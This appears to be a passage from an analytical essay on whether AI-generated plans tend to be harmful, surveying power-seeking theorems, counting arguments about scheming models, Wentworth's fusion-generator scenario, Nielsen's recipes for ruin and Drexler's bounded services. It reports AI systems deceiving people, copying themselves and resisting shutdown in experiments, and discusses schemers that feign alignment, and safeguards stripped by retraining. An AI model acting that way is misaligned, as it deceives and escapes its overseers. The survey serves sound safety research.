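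Comparisons avoid the arithmetic about waiting, but they rely on judges who can see which plan is less harmful, and a planner trained against a judge will also learn whatever fools the judge. The sceptical commenter also worried that a planner proposes bad plans for structural reasons, so filtering its output may leave the source of those plans unchanged. Some researchers would rather start from a distribution they already trust and select from it only mildly, as in designs called quantilizers.

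### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The most rigorous work on instrumental convergence is a set of theorems about agents and their goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) uses a standard model called a Markov decision process. The model has a finite number of states, and actions that move the agent between them with known probabilities. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

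Their measure of power is roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions:

power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable value from the state − reward for being there already).

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If rewards are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a dead end has power 1/2. An agent that can choose between two places to stay permanently has power 2/3, because that is the average of the larger of two such rewards.

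A simplified game of Pac-Man shows what "most" goals means in the theorems. The game can end with Pac-Man dying at once, surviving and getting a cherry, or surviving and getting an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death has the highest value in two of them, and in the other four Pac-Man does best by staying alive. The theorems use the same kind of count, in which every rearrangement of a reward function counts once.

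The main theorem covers agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and the two sets meet a condition on how they overlap. Then, for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. So if an agent can't leave the shutdown state, and several other lasting outcomes are available, most rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown.

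Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They assume only that the decision-maker is retargetable, meaning that rearranging its inputs can change which outcome it picks. Suppose *n* rearrangements each turn every setting of those inputs that leads to outcome A into one that leads to B, and no two of the resulting settings coincide. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to B as to A. The result covers agents that learn by trial and error, and even ones that pick outcomes at random, but not an agent that always does the same thing.

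Turner and Tadepalli's larger example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player explores a deadly temple. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most goals about which screen the game ends on require leaving the room. An older learning algorithm called DQN never leaves, whatever reward it receives, so changing its reward cannot retarget it to outcomes elsewhere. A newer one, Go-Explore, can probably explore the whole level. They speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable and will therefore tend more to seek power.

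These theorems depend on counting every rearrangement equally. Turner and colleagues note that some reward functions are likelier than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good one, but that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. They also say they have no formal account of when seeking power takes it from others. The result isn't true by definition. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a small environment in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal only a third of the time.

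A bigger gap between the theorems and Bensinger's claim is that the theorems are about what an agent will do across different goals, while his claim is about different plans for a fixed goal. Knowing that four out of six goals keep Pac-Man alive isn't enough to work out what share of the routes to the cherry would hurt a bystander. The theorems make it more plausible that power is widely useful, which supports a ratio above one in the odds formula, but we can't use them to calculate the ratio for brain emulation or anything else.

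### What philosophers make of convergence

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants Bostrom's side the assumption that an AI has desires, and treats them as random because nobody knows anything about them. Gallow represents these desires as numbers, one for each way the world could turn out, and draws the numbers independently from distributions that favour no outcome over any other. For any two acts, a perfectly rational agent is then equally likely to prefer either one. With three acts to choose from, each has at least a 25 percent chance of being chosen.

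Gallow does find some weak biases. If the strengths of the agent's desires follow a bell curve, the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected value of an act with a certain result varies as widely as the desires do, while that of an act with many possible results is an average and tends to fall near the middle. The act with the certain result is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations with three acts, the chances of the agent choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 percent. The agent is also biased toward preserving its desires and toward acts that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no bias toward survival, self-improvement or gathering resources as such, and concludes that convergence at best weakly supports the prediction of catastrophe.

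Much of this comes from what Gallow allows an agent to care about. Many earlier models let two different acts lead to exactly the same outcome, but Gallow counts how an outcome came about as part of the outcome. His reason is that an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might not want to interrupt its calculation to take humanity apart. This approach seems right for an agent with unknown desires, but it has less force against Bensinger's argument, which starts from a known goal. His random plan only has to end in a working emulation, however horrible the steps that lead to it.

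Others question different steps. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, again separates the claim that something would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, says the argument needs an account of what promoting a goal means, and that two existing kinds of account don't yield the dangerous conclusion. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation was the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow had confirmed.

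Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that convergence extends to killing everyone. A state can seek power without obliterating its rivals, perhaps because it cares a little about the people who live in them. Similarly, a search for plans might give some small weight to human lives. Whether a small weight is enough depends on how much a plan would gain by ignoring those lives.

### The objection to counting

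*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of the reasoning behind these claims. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect Xs unless we have a strong reason to expect Ys. Critics dispute the inference, usually by saying that there is a strong reason to expect Ys.

In an old version of the objection, critics pointed out that almost any random string of code would crash, but most programs people use run, because nobody writes them at random. Defenders replied that new programs often crash, and users see only what is left after debugging. They added that people may not get to debug an AI that tries to take over the first time it works. The critics answered that the first such AIs will be weak, so people will have plenty of harmless crashes to learn from. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the AI arguments to the creationist argument that working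 proteins are so rare among possible proteins that evolution could never have produced them. Evolution did produce them, because it doesn't draw each protein from scratch. But it has also produced things nobody would have asked for, like the cannibalism in Yudkowsky's example.

The best-known attack on counting arguments is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024). It disputes the claim that training will probably produce schemers, AIs that pretend to share their developers' aims while waiting for a chance to gain power. Belrose and Pope reply with a parody about overfitting, in which a neural network memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. Consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to match inputs to answers has over 430 million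 digits. In their example, the network trains on 992 problems. Of all the functions that get those 992 right, the share that gets even half the other problems right is too small for ordinary software to compute. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, but such networks learn to generalise.

Ordinary training finds good networks even though bad ones exist. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that do almost perfectly on their training data and no better than chance on anything else. These bad networks lie close to the good ones. In one case, ordinary training found a network with 98.5 percent accuracy on new data, while bad networks all around it stayed below 53 percent.

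Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its answers depend on how one divides up the possibilities. They also reject the appeal to simplicity. If "simple" means "short in a language that gives short names to likely things", then calling schemers simple just means calling them likely, which assumes what was supposed to be proved.

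Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that counting and simplicity are the same argument. Suppose a system's memory has *N* bits, and producing some behaviour fixes *L* of them. The other *N* − *L* bits can take any value, so 2^(*N*−*L*) settings produce the behaviour. A behaviour that takes one bit less to specify gets twice as many settings. True addition can therefore have more settings than the many memorised alternatives, because it takes far fewer bits to specify. Counting settings this way predicts that networks generalise. Others in the discussion still expected most of the generalisations that such a count favours to be ones people don't want.

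Another commenter asked why counting the possibilities still matters once each one has a weight. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is near 60 percent. The commenter also described an AI trained on a video game in which the coin it should collect was always at the right-hand end. It learned to run right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin around in a couple of percent of the training games was enough to fix this. Byrnes answered that a much more capable AI could have almost any goal and still give the right answers in training in order to get what it wants later, so training wouldn't weed out the bad goals. He accepts that counting is negligible evidence of doom if this kind of scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

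The parody is a good argument against giving every function or goal the same probability. It doesn't refute Bensinger's random draw, which is explicitly weighted, but it casts doubt on his other premise, that machine learning resembles such a draw in the ways that matter. Training is strongly biased toward some solutions, and that bias has often been helpful for the tasks people have tried. It is uncertain whether it would also be helpful for plans unlike anything in the training data, as a decisive plan would almost certainly be.

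Belrose and Pope also give the example of a hospital system that asks a language model for many possible operation plans, scores each with a program trained to predict malpractice lawsuits, and picks the one with the lowest score. They argue that if the system generated more candidates, it would find plans that fool the scoring program rather than blackmail the hospital's managers. One such plan would have the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate.

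That usefully corrects the idea that more search always means more scheming. But the plan is still bad for the patient and fails at what the hospital wanted, whereas Bensinger's argument is about plans that succeed. A scoring program that could recognise such plans would have to be much better than this one, and it might rate effective blackmail highly.

### How alien the plans are

Direct evidence would come from asking AI systems for many ambitious plans, checking which would work, and comparing the share of those that are harmful with the share for human planners. This is very hard to do safely when the plans are for a superhuman feat of technology. Most of the available evidence is about the motives of AI systems, which affect the plans they are likely to propose.

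The philosopher Joe Carlsmith weighs this evidence in the eighth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic. He is responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training will produce a tangle of strange drives that become lethal in powerful systems. Carlsmith thinks current AI systems are less alien than this suggests. They learn human concepts such as honesty very early, from human writing. Evolution could not have aimed people directly at genetic fitness in the same way, because they had no concept of it until recently. Fairly simple training has also produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations.

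AI systems in experiments have deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and resisted being shut down, but Carlsmith says they have mostly done so for reasons people can recognise, such as being helpful, preventing harm or finishing the task. He knows of no especially worrying case in which an AI went rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal. He doesn't take this as settled, because some of the AIs' written reasoning that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in their work on scheming strikes him as the product of a strange mind, and he thinks the strangeness may well persist or grow. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* is harsher on the book, arguing that its thesis about alien preferences rests on an analogy with evolution rather than a testable theory.

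Human motives are only partly reassuring. Someone who very much wants to finish a task can do terrible things to finish it. If an AI deceives its operators in order to be helpful, its plan is easy to understand but still includes deception.

Carlsmith's more important argument is that AI motives can be quite alien without being catastrophic. He accepts that if an AI optimizes the whole long-run future very hard, small errors in its values could ruin everything. He would expect even an AI with perfect long-term values to take over, since it could then do more good. So he wants AI systems that follow instructions and refuse certain kinds of action, such as lying or resisting shutdown, whatever those actions might achieve. He thinks such refusals can tolerate more error. Image classifiers are somewhat similar, since they make mistakes no person would make but are still reliable enough for many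 uses.

A refusal of this kind removes some harmful plans before the search selects one. Suppose it removes 99 percent of them in the invented example above. For human teams, the chance that a successful plan is harmful falls from 2 percent to about 0.02 percent. For the length-weighted draw, the odds of harm fall from 1,000:1 to only 10:1, so a successful plan still has about a 91 percent chance of being harmful.

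Carlsmith calls this problem "nearest unblocked neighbor". An AI that won't lie may find a way to take over without lying, and the more routes it has, the less each prohibition helps. He thinks people can close some routes from outside by limiting what the AI can do, and he is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability than about very powerful ones. Relying on strange motives to hold back a system smarter than people still seems extremely dangerous to him. If people do end up in that position with the first such systems, he wants them to get out of it quickly.

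## The case that some results are dangerous however they were found

An AI with none of the strange motives that worry Carlsmith could still give people something dangerous. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, Wentworth (2020) imagines asking GPT-N, a future version of the GPT language models, to design a fusion generator that he could build in his garage to power his house. The design works, he shares the plans online, and soon everyone has cheap, clean power. The generator is also easy to turn into a bomb. GPT-N would have told him this if he had asked, but he never thought to, and nothing prompted GPT-N to mention it. Other people eventually work it out, and then anyone can make a thermonuclear weapon at home.

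Neither Wentworth nor GPT-N is trying to make a weapon in this story. The search finds what he asked for, and the answer is honest. His mistake is publishing the plans, which he does because he doesn't know one fact about them. The substitution test gives the same result. If a human engineer had spent thirty years inventing the same generator without thinking about weapons, then published the design, the world would be in the same position.

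Yudkowsky worries instead about the steps a plan takes to reach its goal. His outcome pump kills the mother on the way to its goal, and he expects a strong AI's plan to include steps that get around anyone who might interfere. But someone who checked every step of building and running Wentworth's generator would find nothing to object to, because the harm comes later, from what other people can do with it. Wentworth's argument about plans to cure cancer, in *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, is closer to Yudkowsky's.

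The fusion story doesn't show that every search would have led to the same problem. Suppose there are a hundred workable designs for a garage generator, and ninety of them are easy to turn into bombs. A search that ignores weapons and is equally likely to return any of the designs will return a dangerous one nine times out of ten. Adding "and hard to turn into a weapon" to the request leaves only the other ten designs, which takes about 3.3 more bits of selection. But if all hundred designs are easy to turn into bombs, every successful search returns a dangerous one, whatever its base distribution. Wentworth's story fits both cases, but the kind of search stops mattering only in the second.

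### Relying on the user to ask

Some people hope to make AI safer by limiting it to reversible actions. Wentworth answers that sharing information is irreversible, and that an AI that shares none is nearly useless. He also thinks his story is a problem for tool AI, which leaves every action to people. He compares tool AI to a table saw, which is safe as long as the operator uses it safely. Operators usually can, because a saw's dangers are obvious. But people want powerful AI for problems that are too complicated for them, where they are least likely to know what to ask.

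In the comments, Wentworth tells a story about an aeroplane whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, until somebody fixed a small rubber wheel to one of the levers. He regards this as a fault in the design more than in the pilots. He wants the designers of an AI to deal with a danger once, so that users don't have to avoid it every time. If each use carries an independent chance *p* of a serious mistake, then over *n* uses

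chance of at least one serious mistake = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a one-in-10,000 chance per use, 10,000 uses give about a 63 percent chance of at least one.

A commenter replied that accident rates have been falling for centuries as people learn how accidents happen, so the number of risky uses might shrink exponentially. If there were 1,000 risky uses in the first year and the number halved every year after that, there would be about 2,000 in total. With the same one-in-10,000 chance for each use, the total risk would be about 18 percent, which is much lower than 63 percent but still high for a mistake that nobody can undo.

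The same commenter said that no tool is completely safe, and that the usual argument for tool AI is only that the AI won't work against its users. The fusion story doesn't contradict that narrower claim, because GPT-N isn't working against anyone.

Another comment gives a reason the source of a design might matter after all. Suppose 99 percent of the people able to invent such a generator would notice the danger and keep quiet, while the other 1 percent would miss it and publish. Every published design would then come from that 1 percent. A model trained to continue human writing would imitate one of them if given the opening of an article on how to build a fusion reactor. The base distribution would therefore favour careless designs, even though most inventors are careful.

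### Nielsen's recipes for ruin

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written a book on neural networks, thinks the problem is more fundamental than careless requests. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) he introduced the term "recipe for ruin". *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) defines this as a simple, cheap set of instructions that a person or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He says nobody knows of one today, but he expects people to find some eventually, and much sooner with artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning a system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

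Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that people will build systems that discover important truths because they want the benefits of understanding the world. But useful truths are often closely related to dangerous ones. Quantum mechanics, for example, helped produce modern electronics and much of molecular biology, as well as nuclear weapons. He doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the weapons. If he is right, even an honest search for medical or physical knowledge will sometimes turn up something that could kill a great many people.

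Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes how this danger can arise in biology. Someone who learns to control a process well enough to improve its results can often use the same control to make them worse. He admits that nuclear weapons don't fit this pattern neatly, because they depend on crossing a threshold rather than on using the same control in reverse. He says logic can't settle whether deeper understanding does more good than harm, because the answer depends on the universe we happen to live in.

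For Nielsen, the main issue is how much power an ASI gives to whoever uses it, including the ASI itself. A completely obedient system could do enormous damage if it worked for a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that tried to make weapons of mass destruction in the 1990s. Since the power would still be there with people in charge, Nielsen thinks many people are wrong to conclude that there is no serious danger just because they find it implausible that an AI would escape human control.

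Nielsen expects training the systems to refuse dangerous requests to be an unstable solution. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal that anyone can pursue, but the line between safe and dangerous knowledge depends on what people agree to, and armies and open-source groups will draw it differently from consumer companies. The safeguards can also be cheap to remove. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly released language model to be far more helpful with dangerous biology.

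This argument assumes that many groups will have such systems. In a postscript to the 2025 essay, Nielsen discusses Byrnes's objection that if one ASI ends up dominating the world, alignment is exactly what matters. Nielsen answers that alignment is only one part of making ASI safe and that companies already have strong reasons to work on it. I don't think that fully answers the objection, since a dominant system that cared about people could decline to look for recipes for ruin and stop others from looking. But getting to such a world would probably take something like the decisive plan Yudkowsky wants, with all the dangers of carrying it out.

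Nielsen's claim that such recipes exist is hard to test. As he says, any route to disaster that people can describe today didn't take superhuman intelligence to find, and responsible people are reluctant to describe the worst ones in detail. He thinks opinions depend heavily on training, and that physicists and chemists are readier than economists to believe the physical world contains this much undiscovered destructive power. His historical examples show that useful and dangerous discoveries can come from the same science, but they don't show that there is a cheap and easy way to ruin civilisation still to be found.

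### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear bombs need material that is very hard to produce, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if common household materials had been enough. Szilard would have wanted other physicists to stop publishing, but persuading them would have meant explaining why, which would have spread the secret. Even if he had succeeded, someone else would have made the same discovery later. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that bombs turned out to be hard to make.

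The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the world can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, or make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

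Bostrom describes four ways for a technology to be a black ball:

- It makes mass destruction so easy that a few people who want it are enough (Type-1). Wentworth's generator belongs here.
- It gives powerful actors a strong reason to do something devastating (Type-2a), as when whichever country launches its nuclear missiles first would escape retaliation.
- It gives a great many people a reason to do a little harm each, and the total is devastating (Type-2b). His example is a much worse version of global warming.
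- It carries a hidden risk, so that people who expect it to be beneficial cause a catastrophe by accident (Type-0).

A decisive plan could easily create the Type-2a problem. If two governments each had a plan that would permanently stop the other from building advanced AI, each would have a reason to act first, even if neither plan involved deception.

Nielsen notes that his recipes are a more extreme case than Bostrom's black balls, which can be expensive and difficult to make. He also stresses that a technology's danger depends on the world it enters. A disease that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune, and long-range missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield is developed first. So a result can be dangerous no matter who finds it, but still not be dangerous everywhere and at all times.

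### Drexler's list of risks

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) is much more optimistic about the search itself, and argues that bounded AI services could do planning safely. But he also describes risks that would remain. He says AI services are neutral in themselves but could give people who already want to do harm new ways to do it, including some nobody has imagined yet.

Services could also do damage without malice. A service that helps one person may threaten another's job, privacy or military security, and both may have legitimate interests. Other services could please the people they harm, as addictive games already do. Drexler thinks the problem of handling these may be intractable because it involves people's values as well as policy.

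Some items on his list are about the systems more than their results. A full range of services would include building AI agents, so somebody could use that service to build a dangerous one. Several connected services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. But malicious users, economic disruption and addictive products could cause harm even if every service did exactly what its customer asked and then stopped.

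### Defence, further questions and restricted access

Drexler's answer to malicious users is that advanced services could also help people detect and defend against them. Nielsen compares this to how people deal with fire. They change building materials, install alarms and enforce fire codes rather than trying to make matches that can't burn anything down. In the 2025 essay he cites an estimate that fire cost the United States about 1.9 percent of its economic output in 2014, with $273 billion spent on protection and $55 billion in losses.

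Societies have dealt with thousands of new technologies in this way, and Nielsen expects it to keep working in the short term. He is less hopeful about the longer term, because new threats can appear as fast as research moves, while defences often have to wait for institutions to change. Bostrom would therefore slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. That helps where protection is possible, but it leaves the problem of what Nielsen calls dominant recipes for ruin, which are extremely hard to defend against whatever other technologies people have.

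Asking more questions would have prevented the disaster in Wentworth's story, but someone has to think of the right ones. In a forum discussion, *what are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, one participant asks whether a request for a fusion reactor that limits radiation also covers toxic chemicals, waste heat and interference from the magnets. Another suggests dividing the work into subtasks for people to check. Neither a longer list of side effects nor a check of each subtask would necessarily reveal that the finished reactor makes a good bomb, because that danger comes from how other people use it.

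A broader question, such as "What is the worst thing anyone could do with this design?", would probably have worked on GPT-N. The designers could have the system answer it every time, which is close to what Wentworth wants. One commenter on *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* goes further and proposes a system that helps only once it is confident the user understands the consequences. In the fusion case, the system would keep discussing the design until the user understood and approved of what the generator would do to society.

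These measures don't help with a user who understands the danger and wants the design anyway. They also can't reveal a danger that the AI has missed. Before the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15 because an ingredient they had expected to contribute nothing contributed a great deal.

The remaining option is to restrict who receives the result. Another commenter suggested keeping a system like GPT-N secret and letting a committee use it only for work on AI alignment. The reply was that restricting access is necessary but not enough, because a small group of well-meaning users could also ask for a generator, forget to ask about bombs and release the design. They could make the same kind of mistake when asking for a solution to alignment.

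If the group does recognise the danger, keeping the design to itself can help a lot. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows within several powers of ten how many such people it would take to cause it. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 10 percent of the uncertainty if that spans three powers of ten and 5 percent if it spans six. Giving a design to a thousand people instead of a billion lowers the number who have it and want mass destruction by six powers of ten, if the thousand are no more dangerous than anyone else.

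That protection lasts only until the design leaks or somebody else discovers it, and Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best. Controlling materials can work for longer, as it has with nuclear weapons, but it fails when the ingredients are already widely available. Restricting access also does little to stop a decisive plan, because a single government or company can carry it out.

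## The case for splitting the work among bounded services

Yudkowsky and Bensinger mostly imagine one system that takes in a whole problem and returns a complete, decisive plan. Drexler thinks developers can get equally good results from many systems that each do a limited job, and that working this way can avoid most of the classic dangers.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler calls what such a system provides a service, which delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His main example is machine translation, where the task ends once the text is translated. The system may know a lot of history, psychology and chemistry, because that knowledge improves its translations, but nothing that happens in the world next year affects how well it has done its job. So a service can be bounded without being weak or ignorant, and he expects some services to be superintelligent.

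Drexler also separates doing a task from building the system that does it. Building a translation system is a limited job too, with its own budget and deadline, so another service can do it. With services for designing, training and testing new services, people could get a system for almost any task on request. He calls the collection "comprehensive AI services" and counts it as a form of general intelligence, even if no single system in it can do everything. Some of the services may be agents, but the collection doesn't need a general agent to run it.

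### Why the bounds matter

Drexler accepts instrumental convergence, but only for goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system whose job ends in ten seconds gains nothing by making sure it is still running next week. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. People usually cite it to show that a superintelligence could have terrible goals, but Drexler points out that it also allows a superintelligence to have small ones.

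A goal can sound small without being bounded. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that a machine trying to play the best possible chess might try to turn every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery. An instruction to choose a move within a minute on a particular computer would bound the task by limiting its time and hardware.

He makes a similar point about strong optimization, which Yudkowsky regards as dangerous in itself. Drexler argues that optimizing a system harder for a limited task can make it safer, because this strips out whatever the task doesn't need. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, and a bus will never set a speed record. For this to work, the system's objective has to charge it for the resources it uses and for side effects. A simple version would be

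score = quality of the result − *a* × resources used − *b* × side effects,

where the developers choose the prices *a* and *b*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a translation system scores 90 points for quality using one unit of computing power, and could score 92 by seizing a thousand more units. If its objective subtracts one point for each unit used, it scores 89 without the extra units and −909 with them, so a stronger optimizer is more certain to leave them alone. If the objective has no penalty for computing power, a stronger optimizer is more certain to seize them. Yudkowsky and Drexler can both be right about strong optimization, because they have different objectives in mind.

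The penalty on resource use covers only what the developers measure, so a strong optimizer might use machines they don't track. The penalty also has to keep up with the value of the task. If preventing a catastrophic AI is worth a billion points, losing one point for each of a thousand extra units of computing power would barely discourage the system. Developers would then need a hard limit, such as giving the system no way to reach other computers.

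### How a design task divides

Drexler tests his approach on engineering design, which he admits seems to require the kind of AI usually considered dangerous. A good design system has to model the outside world, make plans and talk with people. A system with those abilities might use people as unwitting tools, as Bostrom feared. Drexler expects great demand for such systems anyway.

He then looks at the separate jobs that design involves. Suppose a town wants a footbridge. One system talks with the town's officials, studies their sketches and writes an informal description of what they want. Another turns the description into a technical specification, with a span, a load and a budget. An earlier version of the scheme, in an appendix to *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), also alerts the client when requirements are ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible to meet. Other systems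 repeatedly generate, simulate and score designs, and a library keeps the best new ideas for later projects.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves | What it has of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting people | Conversation, sketches, earlier designs | An informal description, questions for the client | What the client says they want |
| Specifying | The informal description | Formal objectives and limits | The whole design goal, in writing |
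| Generating options | The specification, designs from the library | Candidate designs | A copy of the specification |
| Evaluating options | Candidates, the specification, simulations | Scores | The standard that picks the winner |
| Implementing | A design that has passed screening | A bridge, reports on how it performs | Instructions for one project |

None of these systems has the job of improving itself or steering the whole world toward some preferred state. Several of them read a document that states the design goal, but the town doesn't tell them why it wants a bridge. Generating and evaluating designs is still a search, however, and its selection strength is the same whether one machine does the work or fifty.

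The important difference is what the search can choose from. If a generator's base distribution contains only arrangements of steel and concrete, searching harder will find better bridge designs but not a plan to bribe the planning board. An agent with the goal of getting a bridge built would have bribery among its options.

This protection is harder to get when the plan is to stop every dangerous AI project, because the plan has to account for what people will do. Drexler recognised the problem in 2015. He wrote that reasoning from ends to means runs along a continuum from circuit design to strategic planning, and warned that even a system that formally follows his scheme could pose unacceptable risks.

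Drexler regards human oversight as part of design rather than something that slows it down, because a designer has to find out what the client wants. He would add models that predict what people approve and disapprove of, to catch concerns the client forgot to mention. The systems would also report possible risks and failures to users and regulators. Such a report could help in a case like Wentworth's fusion generator, if it covered misuse as well as accidents. Drexler admits that oversight alone won't prevent enormous problems, because people can get exactly what they think they want and still be worse off.

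### Curing cancer as one task or many

Soares used cancer research to show how a harmless-sounding task could go wrong. A superintelligent system that has to cure a patient's cancer without harming the patient might still steal resources, cover the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnap people to experiment on. Wentworth has a similar worry about most of the complete plans for curing cancer.

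Drexler replies that nobody has to ask for a complete plan. Some systems could develop laboratory techniques, run experiments or model cells, while others compare funding proposals or manage projects. Reviewers and competing teams would criticise the results. Doctors and patients would still decide on treatment, and regulators, legislatures and citizens' groups would still oversee the field. Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers training one generic system to do all this as a single task.

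When the work is split among bounded services, a system that models tumours has no means of kidnapping anyone, and a prisoner would not help it do its task. A system that plans clinical trials could propose an unethical one, but the law generally requires people to review trial proposals, and Drexler counts that review as part of the research. AI tools could help reviewers by describing how each proposal would affect people and flagging the parts reviewers are most likely to object to.

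The case for splitting the work is convincing for cancer partly because existing institutions have worked out how to divide the research and who can veto what. No comparable institution exists for stopping every dangerous AI project. Even if that task were divided, somebody would still have to deal with a government that refuses to cooperate. That job, however narrow, is to overcome human opposition, the part of a decisive plan that worries Soares most.

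### Limiting what a problem-solver knows

In 2015 Drexler considered a harder case, in which AI systems can rapidly improve AI systems, nobody understands how they work inside, and people use them anyway because they are so valuable. He proposed controlling what each system knows. The "MDL" in the title of his paper, "MDL Intelligence Distillation", stands for minimum description length, roughly the number of bits in the shortest complete description of something.

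The process starts with a powerful AI that can rewrite other AI systems. The developers don't ask it for a smarter system. They ask it for the smallest one that can still learn:

distilled learner = the shortest system that still passes a broad set of learning tests.

Making the system this small removes facts it could learn later. Infants are born knowing no words but can learn any language, and no one, however intelligent, could deduce the vocabulary of Chinese from general principles. Drexler expects detailed plans about the outside world to disappear as well, since they take up space and don't help with the tests. The developers can replace a strangely complicated structure with a simpler one without understanding the original.

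The developers then train copies of the learner in separate subjects and record everything they teach each one. One copy might learn the structural, thermal and aerodynamic problems of very fast aircraft, but nothing about language or politics. Another round of compression can remove its ability to learn. The developers can also start every task from the same saved copy, so that the system remembers nothing from earlier tasks.

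Splitting the work is attractive because a system with no information about people can't work out how to deceive them, however strongly it searches. But Drexler thinks the limits of what a system could infer, though sometimes clear, as with vocabulary, can be extremely hard to judge for everyday facts about the world. The drawings for an aircraft seat, for example, reveal a lot about the human body. He also warns that people could combine safe specialists into a system with effectively unlimited abilities. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that published his proposal, described the range of safe uses as an open question.

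Somebody planning a pivotal act could use AI specialists that know little about the wider world to work on the chemistry of computer chips. These specialists would be much less useful for predicting how rival laboratories and governments will respond, because that requires the knowledge Drexler wants to keep from them.

By 2019 he was relying less on keeping systems ignorant. He offered a version of the compression scheme as one option for developers who were already close to disaster. For ordinary services, he used translation to argue that a system can know a great deal about the world and still stick to a narrow job.

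### Proposers, critics and executors

Large language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including writing about politics and deception, so their developers can't rely on keeping them ignorant. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) adapted his approach to these models. An "agency" here is an organization, like a travel agency or a government agency.

In an open agency, people give a goal to several models, which propose different plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and people choose among them, discarding most. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

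Drexler contrasts an open agency with a single agent that keeps its goals and plans inside itself. Such an agent might hide its plan or resist a change of goal. In an open agency, the proposers have to write their plans down because other systems will carry them out. The critics can reject a plan that is badly explained, and changing the goal only takes a new prompt.

His everyday example is travel planning, where an AI suggests trips, the traveller picks one, and the AI makes the reservations. He thinks the same pattern would work for building a factory or developing a drug. He has no objection to single agents for driving or playing board games, since one person can do those jobs and they require quick decisions.

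Drexler says he is dividing up roles, not necessarily systems, so one extremely capable model could propose the plans, criticise them and carry them out. This is a big change from the comparison with race cars and buses, where a system was safe partly because it couldn't do anything else. A system in an open agency might be able to do almost anything, and safety depends on what its role lets it see and do and on who checks its work. Drexler thinks designers can keep the systems from colluding by giving them different training, information and aims, though others dispute this.

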